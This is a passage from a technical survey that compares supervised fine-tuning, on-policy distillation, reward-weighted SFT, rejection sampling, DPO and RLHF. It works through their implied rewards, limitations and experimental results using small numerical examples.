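
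Another difficulty is that the same value of λ can mean a small step at one point in a response and a large one at another, depending on how much the teacher and the reference model differ there. *D2-OPD* (Fang, Wang and Pei, 2026) therefore limits the KL divergence between the target and the teacher at each token. When Qwen3-8B was distilled into Qwen3-4B-Base, OPD averaged 27.6% on math competitions, ExOPD 32.1% and the paper's method 47.2%. Without extrapolation, the method reached 34.2%, so extrapolation added 13 points. The student still scored far below the teacher's 77.8%. In another setting, where the teacher's earlier version was unavailable, ExOPD scored 33.8%, below OPD's 38.9%.

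A model can also extrapolate from its own training. *RISE* (Li, Yavuz and Joty, 2026) alternates RL updates with distillation towards an exaggerated version of the model's recent change. To measure how much exaggeration was possible before performance suffered, they scaled up the change in a 1.7-billion-parameter model's weights during ordinary RL. Doubling the change at step 50 raised the score on AIME 2024 problems by 7.3 points. Doubling it at step 100 lowered the score by 15 points, and by step 200 even a factor of 1.5 lowered it by 7.7. The best direction from the starting point stops being the best as the model improves, much as B's share peaks and then falls in the three-response example.

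The direction also needs to depend at least partly on whether answers are correct. When Li and colleagues removed the RL updates and amplified only the changes from self-distillation, accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark fell to 2.4% within 60 steps, and responses grew until they reached the length limit.

Scaling amplifies errors as readily as skills. In the truncated-list experiments, one student made the error in 1.3% of its samples before distillation, and its teacher made it in 19.4%. The formula predicts an error rate of 43% at λ = 1.4. After distillation at that value, the student made the error in nearly half of its samples, compared with about a fifth at λ = 1.

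Even without extrapolation, a model that gives good demonstrations can be bad at scoring another model's responses. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-4B as the teacher for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The teacher's own answers hit the length limit only 2.1% of the time and never showed severe repetition. Yet before training, the student responses it scored highest were overlong and repetitive. After training, 99.4% of the student's answers hit the limit and 38% were severely repetitive. This is probably because the next token is easy to predict once a text starts repeating, so a model gives it high probability even if it would rarely start such a loop. Excluding responses that reached the length limit from training reduced the problem.

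A student can also match its teacher on familiar tasks without matching it everywhere. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) distilled Qwen3-32B into Qwen3-8B, and the student reached 99.3% of the teacher's score on two easier math benchmarks. On harder competitions, the student ended 3.7% below its own starting score, although the teacher was generally better than the student there. Combining a stronger teacher with broader training problems removed this loss.

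### Can SFT outperform its demonstrators?

One objection is that SFT can surpass its demonstrators without a different reward. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a chess model to imitate game transcripts, and it sometimes played better than every player in the data. They proved that low-temperature sampling can make this possible. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales, so a low temperature favours the most likely choices.

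The gain comes from averaging out errors that the demonstrators don't share. Suppose that three demonstrators each answer a question correctly 60% of the time and otherwise each make a different mistake. The SFT model gives the correct answer with probability 0.6 and each of the three mistakes with probability 0.13. Sampling at temperature T = 0.5 raises the probability of the correct answer to 87%, and always taking the most likely answer raises it to 100%. If all three made the same mistake 60% of the time, lowering the temperature would make the model worse.

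This improvement comes from changing the sampling after training. A model that matches p_demo and samples at T = 1 gets exactly the demonstrators' average score on each prompt, whatever the reward. For a single choice, low-temperature sampling is the extrapolation formula with a uniform reference model and λ = 1/T. It favours the demonstrators' most common choices, whereas extrapolation with the actual reference model favours choices they make more often than that model does. In the running example, T = 0.5 gives (0.24, 0.66, 0.11), while λ = 2 with the actual reference model gives (0.11, 0.60, 0.29).

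Neither can put the sonnet first when the demonstrators usually write free verse. Low temperature also strengthens any habit that most demonstrators share. At T = 0.5, it would raise the rate of bullet points in the earlier example from 60% to 69%.

A model trained on diverse demonstrators can do more than average out their errors. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) calls this averaging skill denoising and distinguishes it from skill selection, where a model draws on whichever expert knows the subject, and skill generalisation, where it combines knowledge as no single expert did. The paper studies these with simulated experts that each know part of a network of facts, and finds that several kinds of diversity in the data help. Through skill selection, SFT can beat every individual across a range of subjects without beating the best demonstrator in any of them. Skill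 generalisation goes further because it concerns prompts that the demonstrations do not cover. For those prompts, the data leave the implied reward undefined, and the result depends on what the network infers.

SFT can outperform individual demonstrators, and sometimes all of them, when their errors differ or their knowledge is complementary. However, it offers no way to correct a preference or mistake that most of them share.

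### When a reward improves on the demonstrations

For RLHF to surpass the demonstrations, the learned reward has to be accurate enough and the demonstrators have to be far enough from optimal. Write r̂ for the learned reward and q for true quality, on the same scale. Then

E_π[q] − E_demo[q] = ( E_π[r̂] − E_demo[r̂] ) − ( E_π[r̂ − q] − E_demo[r̂ − q] )

The first bracket is the improvement measured by the reward model r̂. The second is how much more r̂ overrates the trained policy's responses than the demonstrators'. Optimisation selects for responses that r̂ overrates, so the second bracket tends to grow during training.

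In the running example, suppose that only B is good and the demonstrators give it half the time, so SFT does too. With β = 0.5, RLHF gives B 76% of the time if the reward is accurate, but only 18% if the reward model wrongly rewards C instead of B. If the demonstrators gave B 95% of the time, RLHF with a perfect reward could improve on SFT by at most five percentage points, and only if β were below 0.26.

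ExOPD's original experiment met both conditions fairly well. RL with checked answers had produced the teachers, so the log ratio contained information about correctness. A teacher that solves 46% of competition problems also leaves plenty of room for improvement. On the three pairs where ExOPD ended no better than the untrained student, RL had added only 2.8 to 6.0 points to the teacher, so a smaller share of the information in the log ratio was probably about correctness.

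Better average accuracy may also come from what Li and Liu call tail reweighting. Cui and colleagues compared students before and after successful OPD on three years of AIME problems. With up to 1,024 attempts per problem, the untrained student solved 73 problems at least once. The trained students solved 65 or 63, depending on the teacher, and none that the untrained student had missed. RISE did increase the number of AIME problems that a model solved at least once in 16 attempts, but 16 attempts are too few to rule out tail reweighting.

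For human demonstrations, the clearest evidence is still that labellers preferred InstructGPT's PPO models to its SFT model. This is consistent with both conditions, but the PPO models also trained on more prompts and on their own responses, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the labellers' different ranking.

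## Choosing the reward by filtering and weighting the data

The SFT loss trains a model towards the distribution its examples come from. A developer who wants a policy other than p_demo can therefore keep the loss and change the examples, by sampling responses from the reference model, scoring them, and discarding or down-weighting the ones that score badly. The developer can again choose the reward, now through the scores, and training still uses only supervised updates.

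### Keeping the responses that pass

The simplest version uses a yes/no score, such as whether a program passes its tests. In rejection sampling, the trainer samples from π_ref and throws away every failure. The responses that remain follow the distribution

π_pass(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × 1[y passes] / P_pass(x)

where P_pass(x) is the probability that a response from the reference model passes. This is the reference model conditioned on passing, and SFT on the remaining responses has it as its target. In the three-response example, suppose that B and C pass and A fails. The reference model passes 40% of the time, and the target is (0, 0.75, 0.25).

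Dymetman calls this the filtered model. It is the limit of KL-regularised RLHF with a yes/no reward as β goes to 0. In the example, A's share under RLHF is 36% at β = 1, 1% at β = 0.2 and about 0.007% at β = 0.1. At β = 0, every mixture of B and C is optimal, and filtering selects one of these mixtures.

Getting one example that passes the filter takes 1/P_pass(x) samples on average. That is 2.5 samples here, but a thousand for a problem the model solves once in a thousand attempts.

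### A lower bound on expected reward

Filtering also has a justification that does not go through the KL penalty. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show that SFT on filtered data maximises a lower bound on expected reward. Let R be 1 for a response that passes and 0 for one that fails. As long as π_ref covers everything π can produce, the expected reward of π is

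E_{y∼π}[R] = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) × ( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) × R(x, y)

Any positive number u is at least 1 + log u. Applying this to the ratio of probabilities gives

E_{y∼π}[R] ≥ Σ_y π_ref(y|x) R(x, y) log π(y|x) + constant

where the constant does not depend on π. The sum counts only responses that pass, so maximising it is SFT on the filtered data. Qin and Springenberg credit the inequality to earlier work in reinforcement learning and argue that people who fine-tune large models have made too little use of it.

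The bound is exact at the reference model and loosens as training moves the model away from it. In the example, the expected reward and the bound are both 0.4 at the start. At the filtered policy (0, 0.75, 0.25), the expected reward is 1 but the bound is 0.77. A model that always answers B also has an expected reward of 1, but its bound is minus infinity.

The looseness of the bound does no harm at the end of training in this case, because the policy that maximises the bound produces only responses that pass, and so also maximises expected reward. The looseness matters more when the network cannot represent the filtered policy or when the same response sometimes passes and sometimes fails.

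Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by multiplying each example's loss by q(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), where q is a delayed copy of the model in training. The bound gets tighter as q gets closer to the current model, but the weights become more uneven, so Qin and Springenberg clip or smooth the weights. They call this importance-weighted SFT and report 66.7% on the AIME 2024 competition problems, better than ordinary SFT on the same data. Zhu and colleagues show that Dynamic Fine-Tuning belongs to the same family, and that its weights grow with the probability the model assigns to a demonstration. Training then concentrates on fewer and fewer examples, so they add a KL penalty.

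### Deriving the weights from the RLHF optimum

A yes/no filter can't express that one passing response is better than another. For graded rewards, one can start from the optimal policy of KL-regularised RLHF, π* = π_ref exp(r/β)/Z, and fit a model to it by forward KL, as SFT fits a model to the demonstrations:

KL(π* ‖ π) = − Σ_y π*(y|x) log π(y|x) + constant

Nobody can sample from π* directly, but substituting its formula turns the sum into an average over samples from the reference model:

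L_w(π) = − E_{y∼π_ref}[ w(x, y) log π(y|x) ], with w(x, y) = exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

This is weighted SFT. The trainer samples from π_ref once, computes a weight for each response, and multiplies that response's SFT loss by the weight. The average weight is 1 because Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) under π_ref.

With rewards of 0 for A, 0 for B and 2 for C, and β = 1, Z is 1.64 and the weights are 0.61, 0.61 and 4.51. Multiplying these weights by the reference probabilities gives (0.37, 0.18, 0.45), the RLHF optimum for these rewards. The SFT-implied reward would give weights of 0.5, 1.67 and 2, and weighted SFT on the model's own samples would have the same target as ordinary SFT on the demonstrations. Ordinary SFT therefore corresponds to one choice of weights, and other finite rewards give different weights.

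The samples have to come from the reference model. If they come from some other distribution μ, such as a public dataset of answers by several models, the same weights lead to a policy proportional to μ exp(r/β), which is the RLHF optimum with μ as the reference.

The weights are always positive, so even a very bad response gets a small push upwards and loses probability only because better responses get larger ones. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF in an SFT Way*, regard this as an advantage. With a negative weight, the loss can fall without limit as the response's probability approaches zero, which can destabilise training. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out the drawback that, without negative examples, the objective favours policies near the distribution that produced the samples, which limits how far training can go before resampling.

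### From reward-weighted regression to SuperHF

The idea is older than RLHF. In 2007, Peters and Schaal used reward-weighted regression to train robot controllers, building on work by Dayan and Hinton from 1997. In its simplest form, the weight is the reward itself, which must be positive, and the target is proportional to π_ref × R. This target is also the RLHF optimum for the reward β log R. Later methods for control replaced the reward with its exponential, which allows negative rewards and adds β as a setting.

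Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, applied repeated filtering to language models using a learned reward model. They suspected that the reward model was the useful part of RLHF and that PPO mostly caused instability. Their method samples a batch of responses (16, for example), keeps those the reward model scores highest, takes one training step on them, and samples again from the updated model.

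Without a restraint, this quickly collapses. With the rewards (0, 0, 2), the best of 16 samples is C whenever C appears at all, which happens 81% of the time. If the model learned that distribution and the trainer repeated the procedure, C would win virtually every time. Mukobi and colleagues therefore add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point:

L_SuperHF(π) = KL(p_best ‖ π) + β KL(π_ref ‖ π)

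where p_best is the distribution of the selected responses. Both terms are forward KLs, so the whole loss remains a supervised one.

With this penalty, the loss for single-token responses like A, B and C is lowest at the mixture (p_best + β π_ref)/(1 + β). A response that the filter always rejects therefore keeps β/(1 + β) of its reference probability, however low its score. At β = 0.1, a harmful response that the reference model gives 10% of the time would still appear 0.9% of the time. RLHF instead multiplies each reference probability by a factor that depends on the reward, so a low enough reward can make the same response as rare as the designer wants.

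In a sweep of 100 runs over training settings, 37% of the PPO runs diverged, while no SuperHF run did. Reward rose during training in 85.4% of the SuperHF runs and in 15.0% of the PPO runs. All models had about 7 billion parameters. With well-chosen settings, the difference was smaller. SuperHF reached a higher reward, but GPT-4 rated the two methods' responses about equally. SuperHF also took longer to train because it still samples responses throughout training. The evidence for SuperHF's stability is stronger than the evidence that it produces better final models.

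### VAR

Du and colleagues derive the exponential weights in the same way as above and call the method Variational Alignment with Re-weighting (VAR). It needs no sampling during training. They took 8,500 examples from OffsetBias, a preference dataset that counteracts common biases of reward models, such as favouring long answers. They weighted each example with a reward model trained on the same dataset and tested the models on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. The table gives average reward scores and, where reported, training time per epoch (one pass through the data).

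| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Time | Llama-3.2-3B | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.2 | | 58.4 | |
| GRPO | 68.2 | 174 minutes | 60.3 (after SFT) | 188 minutes |
| VAR | 67.2 | 42 minutes | 61.5 | 37 minutes |

VAR came within about a point of GRPO on one model and outscored it on the other, taking a quarter to a fifth of the time. The reward model that produced these scores also supplied the training weights, so the scores favour a method that fits it closely. In a more independent check with GPT-4 as the judge, VAR trained from the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B beat the dataset's preferred answers 71.1% of the time, compared with 49.4% for DPO.

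These results don't show how much the weights contribute, because the tables of reward scores and benchmark results don't include ordinary SFT on the same responses. In the benchmark experiments, VAR trained on the highest-rated of four responses to each prompt, so the data was filtered before it was weighted.

Du and colleagues' estimate of Z(x) is also doubtful because it usually cancels out the reward. They compute it from the n responses in a training batch, most of which answer other prompts. They multiply each response's exp(r/β) by the reference model's probability of that response given prompt x, then average the results. The model gives almost no probability to an answer to a different prompt, so the prompt's own response usually dominates the average. The estimate is then close to π_ref(y|x) exp(r/β)/n, and dividing exp(r/β) by it leaves about n/π_ref(y|x).

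As written, the formula can therefore produce weights that barely depend on the reward, unless the code rescales the probabilities, for example by response length. Du and colleagues also tried estimating Z(x) from eight sampled responses per prompt, which hardly changed the benchmark average (68.3 instead of 68.4). The experiments support VAR as a training recipe more than they support its derivation.

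Two papers build on the same algebra. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) proves that weighted SFT is the forward-KL fit to the RLHF optimum for a fixed prompt, and extends the argument to examples in a model's prompt. *DRIFT* (Mu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the weights to conversations in which a model gets several attempts at a problem.

### What weighting still requires

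Weighted SFT needs no policy gradient or critic, but someone still has to supply a checker or train a reward model, and exponential weights magnify errors in the reward. Du and colleagues first tried the standard helpfulness and harmlessness data with its own reward models, which sometimes scored the rejected response above the preferred one. They found that these errors seriously harmed the method, so they switched datasets.

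This approach also needs samples that include good responses. No weight can make a response more likely if it never appears in the samples, so the limits of accessible support apply here as they do to RL. However, an RL run keeps sampling as the model improves and may find responses that were too rare at the start, while a fixed set of samples contains only what the reference model already produced. Fan concludes that ordinary SFT is practically unavoidable as a first stage, because it makes good responses common enough in the reference model's samples to be weighted.

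A small β makes this problem worse even when good responses are present, because most of the total weight falls on a few samples. The usual measure is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that would give an estimate of similar precision. As a fraction of the samples drawn, it is

( E[w] )² / E[w²]

With the rewards (0, 0, 2) and β = 1, the fraction is 1.64²/6.36, or about 42%. The table shows the result of drawing 1,000 samples from π_ref.

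| β | Probability of C in the target | Effective samples out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.23 | 838 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 422 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 135 |
| 0.25 | 0.997 | 101 |

The number levels off at 100 because C makes up a tenth of the samples, and at a small β only C counts. With a yes/no reward, the effective share also levels off at the pass rate. Mu and colleagues derive a worst-case bound in which the number of samples needed grows like exp(2R_max/β), where R_max is the highest possible reward. For R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is 485 million, which is far more pessimistic than a pass rate of one in ten would suggest.

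Graded rewards can come much closer to the pessimistic case. If rewards under the reference model follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the effective fraction is exp(−s²/β²). For s = 1, it is 37% at β = 1, 1.8% at β = 0.5 and about one in nine million at β = 0.25. Because normally distributed rewards have no upper limit, lowering β always shifts weight to rarer responses.

Resampling helps because several small steps can replace a large one. Weighting samples by exp(r), fitting the model, and repeating with samples from the new model gives π_ref exp(2r) after two rounds and π_ref exp(4r) after four. Four rounds at β = 1 therefore have the same target as one round at β = 0.25. In the normal case, each of the four rounds keeps 37% of its samples effective, compared with one in nine million for the single round. But the trainer must now generate new responses as the model changes,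 which accounts for most of the compute RL needs. More rounds also act like a smaller β, so a trainer who keeps going without an anchor steadily weakens the KL penalty.

### Why Z(x) matters across prompts

Z(x) is hard to estimate and doesn't depend on the response, and Fan drops it from the weights when going from one prompt to a dataset. Removing it is correct for a fixed prompt, as in the proof, because there it only rescales the loss. But the training loss sums exp(r/β) log π over many prompts, and Z(x) differs between prompts, so dropping it changes their relative weights.

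Suppose that β = 0.1, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the reference model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 1% of the time. If the weights aren't divided by Z(x), the easy problem gets about 90 times the total weight of the hard one. Filtering that keeps every correct answer creates a similar imbalance, since 100 samples of each problem would leave about 90 examples of the easy one and about one of the hard one. Keeping the same number of examples per problem avoids this imbalance.

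Shifting the reward causes the same problem, although it doesn't change the RLHF optimum. Without Z(x), adding 1 to every score for one prompt multiplies that prompt's weight by exp(10), or about 22,000. A model that could fit every prompt perfectly would still reach the right policy, but a real model shares its parameters between prompts and trains for a limited time, so it would mostly learn from the prompts that happen to have high scores.

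Dividing each weight by the average weight for the same prompt fixes this, provided there are several samples per prompt. But if every sample for a prompt fails, they all get a weight of 1, and the trainer fits the wrong answers at full strength. On average this only keeps the model at the reference policy for that prompt, because the samples came from that policy. It still wastes training on a problem from which the model learns nothing.

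### When chance affects the outcome

So far the model has controlled the whole response, but often the outcome also depends on a tool or a user. A search tool may return a useful page or an irrelevant one, and a user may give a helpful hint or leave. A trajectory is the record of such an exchange, including the model's actions and everything that came back. Weighting whole trajectories by exp(R/β), where R is the total reward, no longer gives the RLHF optimum, because it also gives more weight to trajectories in which the tool or user happened to respond well.

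Suppose that a model has two equally likely actions. The safe action always pays 0.6. The gamble pays 1 half the time and otherwise 0, so its average is 0.5. With β = 0.1:

| | Safe action | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Exponential of the average, exp(E[R]/β) | 403 | 148 |
| Average of the exponentials, E[exp(R/β)] | 403 | 11,014 |
| Choice under RLHF with a KL penalty on the policy | 73% | 27% |
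| Choice under weighted SFT | 4% | 96% |

RLHF averages the reward over chance outcomes before taking the exponential, while weighted SFT takes the exponential first. A trajectory in which the gamble succeeded has a weight proportional to exp(10), or about 22,026, which far outweighs both the losing gambles and the safe choices. The gamble is therefore weighted the same as a certain reward of 0.93. In this example, weighted SFT favors the gamble whenever β is below about 1.2.

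Weighted SFT also makes the model worse than it was before training. Choosing at random earns 0.55 on average, the RLHF policy earns 0.573, and the weighted SFT policy earns 0.504. Collecting more trajectories would not help, because these figures already assume unlimited data.

The derivation fails because weighting the trajectories changes how often the gamble pays off in the data. In the weighted trajectories, it loses only about 5 times in 100,000. A policy can copy the decision to gamble, but it can't control whether the gamble pays off. The derivation holds when the model writes every token itself and a fixed function scores the result, because chance then doesn't affect the outcome of the model's choices.

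Noisy scores are an exception even for single responses. If raters' scores for a response are normally distributed around its true reward with standard deviation σ, exponentiating individual scores has, on average, the same effect as adding σ²/(2β) to the reward. With σ = 0.3 and β = 0.1, this bonus is 0.45. It cancels if every response has equally noisy scores, but otherwise it favours responses that raters disagree about. Fitting a reward model first reduces the problem, because the model learns something closer to an average.

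With a yes/no reward, luck can weaken the preference for the better action but can't reverse it when there is only a single choice. Qin and Springenberg use an example with two levers: one always gives a reward of 1, and the other does so half the time. If the data contain equal numbers of pulls, filtering for success gives a policy that chooses the better lever two thirds of the time. Filtering again on samples from that policy raises the odds from 2:1 to 4:1, and each further round doubles them. In the safe-or-gamble case, repeating the exponential weighting makes the policy worse, because each round multiplies the odds of gambling by 27.

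### Known results on conditioning on success

Researchers encountered this problem earlier in return-conditioned supervised learning, where a model learns to predict the next action from the current state and the total reward, or return, that the trajectory went on to earn. At test time, the user specifies a high return and the model produces the actions that usually preceded one. The Decision Transformer is a well-known example.

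Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, tested this on a gambling task with three actions that appear equally often in the data. One action always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5. A third of the trajectories that earned 1 used this second action, so a model asked for a return of 1 chooses it a third of the time and averages −0.17. They prove that a model trained this way can reliably achieve a requested outcome only if knowing the outcome would not help predict how the environment responds.

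Their remedy, ESPER, sorts trajectories into groups that contain as little information as possible about chance events, then conditions on each group's average return. On the gambling task, where the best possible score is 1, a Decision Transformer scored −0.02 and ESPER scored 1.0. In Connect Four against an opponent that moves partly at random, the Decision Transformer scored 0.80 and ESPER scored 0.99.

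In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) write the learned policy as the data-collecting policy multiplied by the probability that each action leads to the requested return. This is weighted SFT with that probability as the weight. They prove that this policy comes close to the optimal one when the environment is nearly deterministic and the data contain the requested return often enough.

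One of their counterexamples shows that both conditions matter together. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0.99, and a gamble gives 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. The environment is almost deterministic, but conditioning on a return of 1 leads to a policy that always gambles and averages 0.01. With exponential weights at β = 0.1, the policy instead chooses the safe action 99% of the time, because a return of 0.99 gets nearly as much weight as a return of 1. It prefers the gamble only when β is below about 0.002, where the weighting is close to selecting only the highest return.

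Brandfonbrener and colleagues also find that, even in a deterministic environment, a method that learns only from complete trajectories can need a number of samples that grows exponentially with trajectory length, because trajectories that go well at every step are so rare. Methods that estimate the value of individual steps can avoid this by combining good parts of different trajectories.

### What DRIFT assumes about multi-turn trajectories

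Mu and colleagues avoid the problem of chance by assuming that the model's own choices determine the whole trajectory. DRIFT trains a model to correct its answers to mathematics problems. After a wrong answer, the model receives a fixed message telling it to think again, and the episode ends at the first correct answer or after five attempts. The assumption holds in this setting because the message never varies and a checker determines whether each answer is correct. Mu and colleagues state the assumption explicitly and leave unpredictable users and open-ended dialogue to future work.

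The return is higher when the model succeeds earlier and lower when it repeats answers. DRIFT samples several trajectories per problem from the reference model, sets β = 0.1, and divides each weight by the average weight for that problem. The table gives the percentage of problems solved within five attempts, averaged over three mathematics benchmarks. UFO is an online RL method for the same task.

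| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8 | 32.3 |
| Multi-turn SFT | 46.7 | 36.2 |
| UFO | 48.5 | 39.9 |
| DRIFT | 49.5 | 41.2 |

DRIFT took about as long to train as SFT, while UFO became much slower as the number of turns grew. On general-knowledge tests, UFO led by 0.3 points with Qwen and 2.2 points with Llama, but many of the questions are multiple choice, and a model with five attempts can find the answer by elimination.

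In the version that achieved these results, DRIFT trains only on the last response in each trajectory, so it is not quite weighted SFT on trajectories. A wrong answer before the fifth attempt always leads to another turn, so it is never a training example. For the first four attempts, the method is therefore rejection sampling, and its target is the reference model conditioned on a correct answer, whatever the value of β. The exponential weights affect only the fifth attempt and the balance between different problems and histories.

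Mu and colleagues acknowledge that this departs from their theorem. They argue that a large weight on a successful trajectory would otherwise also reinforce the wrong answers before the right one. Training on every turn, with the same trajectories and weights, gave lower accuracy on MATH500. Sampling again from a partly trained model gave a modest further gain, as expected if the fixed set of samples had been limiting the results.

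With real users, DRIFT's weights would favour an attempt that happened to get a useful hint over an equally good attempt that didn't. Correcting for this requires averaging each attempt's outcomes before taking the exponential. The average can be estimated from several replies to the same attempt or by a model that predicts how the conversation will go. Such a model is a critic, one of the networks that switching from PPO to SFT was meant to remove.

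## Why training differs when the optimum is the same

With the right examples or weights, SFT can have the same target policy as KL-regularised RLHF. The two methods can still produce different models, because the network may be unable to represent the target and training rarely reaches it. How a model differs from the target depends on which errors the loss penalises most, whose text the model trains on, and how the trainer represents the reward.

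### When the network cannot represent the target

Suppose half of the demonstrators answer a question in about 100 words and the other half in about 300, with a standard deviation of 30 words in each group. Only 2% of their answers have between 160 and 240 words. The model's answer lengths must follow a single bell curve, but training can adjust its centre and width. SFT would find the curve with the lowest forward KL, while KL-regularised RLHF under the SFT-implied reward would find one with the lowest reverse KL.

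| | Lowest forward KL | Lowest reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 200 words | 100 words |
| Standard deviation | 104 words | 30 words |
| Answers of 160 to 240 words | 30% | 2% |
| Forward KL | 0.55 | 10.4 |
| Reverse KL | 1.27 | 0.69 |

Forward KL makes the model cover both groups, and a single curve that covers both must also cover the gap between them. As a result, almost a third of the answers have a length that the demonstrators hardly ever chose. Reverse KL allows the curve to cover only one group, with a penalty of log 2, or 0.69, so the answers have lengths that some demonstrators would choose. Curves centred on 100 and 300 words score equally well, but a model that starts out with short answers will probably end up at 100.

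A real language model can easily learn that answers come in two lengths. It is more often limited by what it knows. Suppose that 95% of the demonstrators correctly name the mayor of a small town and 5% say that they don't know. The model can't tell which of 100 plausible names is right, so it has to give them all the same probability. It then minimizes the forward KL by naming someone 95% of the time, which makes 94% of its answers wrong. The demonstrators never give a wrong name, so any chance of one makes the reverse KL infinite, and the model minimizes it by always saying that it doesn't know. Both objectives would lead to the demonstrators' policy if the model could represent it.

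### Learning only from the demonstrators' text

Exposure bias arises because SFT trains the model to continue the demonstrators' text, but the trained model has to continue its own, including any mistakes. This difference would disappear if the model matched the demonstrators exactly.

Researchers in imitation learning, where an agent such as a robot learns to copy an expert, have worked out how fast such errors can build up. Suppose that the copy makes an error with probability ε at each step, as long as it is in a situation that the expert would also have reached. After the first error it is in unfamiliar territory, and in the worst case every later step goes wrong too. The expected number of bad steps out of T is then at most

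ε × ( T + (T − 1) + … + 1 ) = ε T(T + 1)/2

which grows with the square of the length. In 2011, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell showed that the growth can be linear if the learner acts for itself and the expert corrects it in the situations it gets into. The bound is then roughly uεT, where u is the most that one error can cost before the learner recovers. With ε = 0.001, a 200-step task has about 19 bad steps in the worst case without correction, and 0.2 if each error costs a single step. At 400 steps the numbers are 71 and 0.4.

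RLHF also trains on the model's own text, although nobody gives the model the right next token. It is doubtful how far the argument applies to language models. Swamy and colleagues point out that a robot can learn to recover from a mistake, whereas a language model can't delete a token it has already written. This objection is weaker for models that reason at length, because they can correct an error later in the text.

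The quadratic growth also comes from counting every later step as a separate failure. RLHF normally scores a complete response once, and the probability that a response contains any error is at most εT, which grows linearly with T. In the example, this probability is 18% for 200 tokens and 33% for 400. Under this measure, the risk from SFT still rises with length, but not quadratically.

On-policy distillation, which keeps the teacher but trains on the student's own text, is only a partial test. Even where it beat SFT, as on mathematics in Yang and colleagues' main experiment, the gain may come from its switch from forward to reverse KL.

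### DPO and its implicit reward

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) changes how the trainer represents the reward. Rafailov and colleagues started from the loss that trains a reward model on pairs of responses. They replaced the reward with β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z(x), the expression that links any reward to its optimal policy. As with any reward shift, log Z(x) cancels, which leaves

L_DPO(π) = − log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

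where y_w is again the preferred response and y_l the other one. The trainer lowers this loss on a fixed set of comparisons, without sampling. The scaled log ratio is the policy's implicit reward. It has the same form as the SFT-implied reward, but comparisons determine it instead of demonstrations.

In the poem example, if readers are indifferent between free verse and limericks, DPO with unlimited comparisons and β = 1 would reach the same policy as RLHF, (0.80, 0.15, 0.05).

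### When RLHF and offline training coincide

Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods can also agree on a limited dataset. They distinguish a global reward model, which reads a complete response and outputs one number, from a local one, which adds up the log-probabilities that a policy gives to the response's tokens. Their main theorem assumes that:

- global and local reward models can express exactly the same reward functions, so that rewards and policies form the same class;
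- both methods find the exact optimum of their losses;
- β is 1, and the RL step rewards the policy's entropy instead of penalising its distance from a reference model, which is equivalent to using a uniform reference model.

Under these assumptions, RLHF and offline likelihood training produce the same policy, however few comparisons there are. Both methods minimise the same preference loss over the same set of functions, so both find the same reward, which equals log π̂ for some policy π̂. With an entropy bonus, the optimal policy for a reward r is proportional to exp(r). Since exp(log π̂) = π̂, the RL step returns the policy that offline training had already found.

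A second theorem extends the result to DPO with an ordinary reference model. It also assumes that the network can represent the policies that, among all possible policies, minimise the offline losses with and without the reference model. This assumption rules out the capacity limits in the examples above.

The assumption about classes is close to normal practice, because developers usually build a reward model from the same network as the policy and replace only its output layer. Information theory also suggests that training a reward model first should gain nothing. The reward model can't contain more information about the labellers' preferences than the comparisons and the network it started from, and sampling from the policy creates no new human judgments.

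### Summaries where online training still won

The same team tested this on a standard task, summarising forum posts, using Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. They used the DPO loss throughout, so a difference in loss could not explain the results. For offline DPO, they trained the policy directly on the human comparisons. For online DPO, they fitted a global reward model to the same comparisons, sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the policy, and used the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries as a new pair. They sampled once before training instead of continuously, so this is a light form of RL. The table gives the percentage of summaries that GPT-4o preferred to a human-written reference.

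| Training | 1.4 billion | 2.8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2 | |
| Online DPO, starting from the SFT model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO, starting from the offline DPO model | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Online training led by about six points with the same human data, starting model and number of updates. Swamy and colleagues considered five explanations before proposing their own:

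- *The policy's own samples are valuable in themselves.* They object that the reward model which labels those samples learned from the same comparisons, so the labels add no information.
- *Offline training fails to keep the policy near the reference model.* Both versions used the same regulariser, and earlier work had found that adding a reverse-KL penalty to DPO did not fully close the gap.
- *Extra samples make optimisation easier.* Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training raised the win rate only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger.
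- *Reward models make better use of varied data.* They built a narrow dataset from the SFT model's own samples, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. Online training on top of offline DPO still raised the win rate from 56.8% to 65.2%.
- *Reward models generalise better to new responses.* The evidence supported this. At 1.4 billion parameters, global reward models gave held-out human choices a likelihood of 0.593, compared with 0.567 for local models and 0.526 for DPO's implicit reward. Global models were also best at picking a good summary out of 25. But this doesn't explain why the same network should learn more from the same data when it outputs one number.

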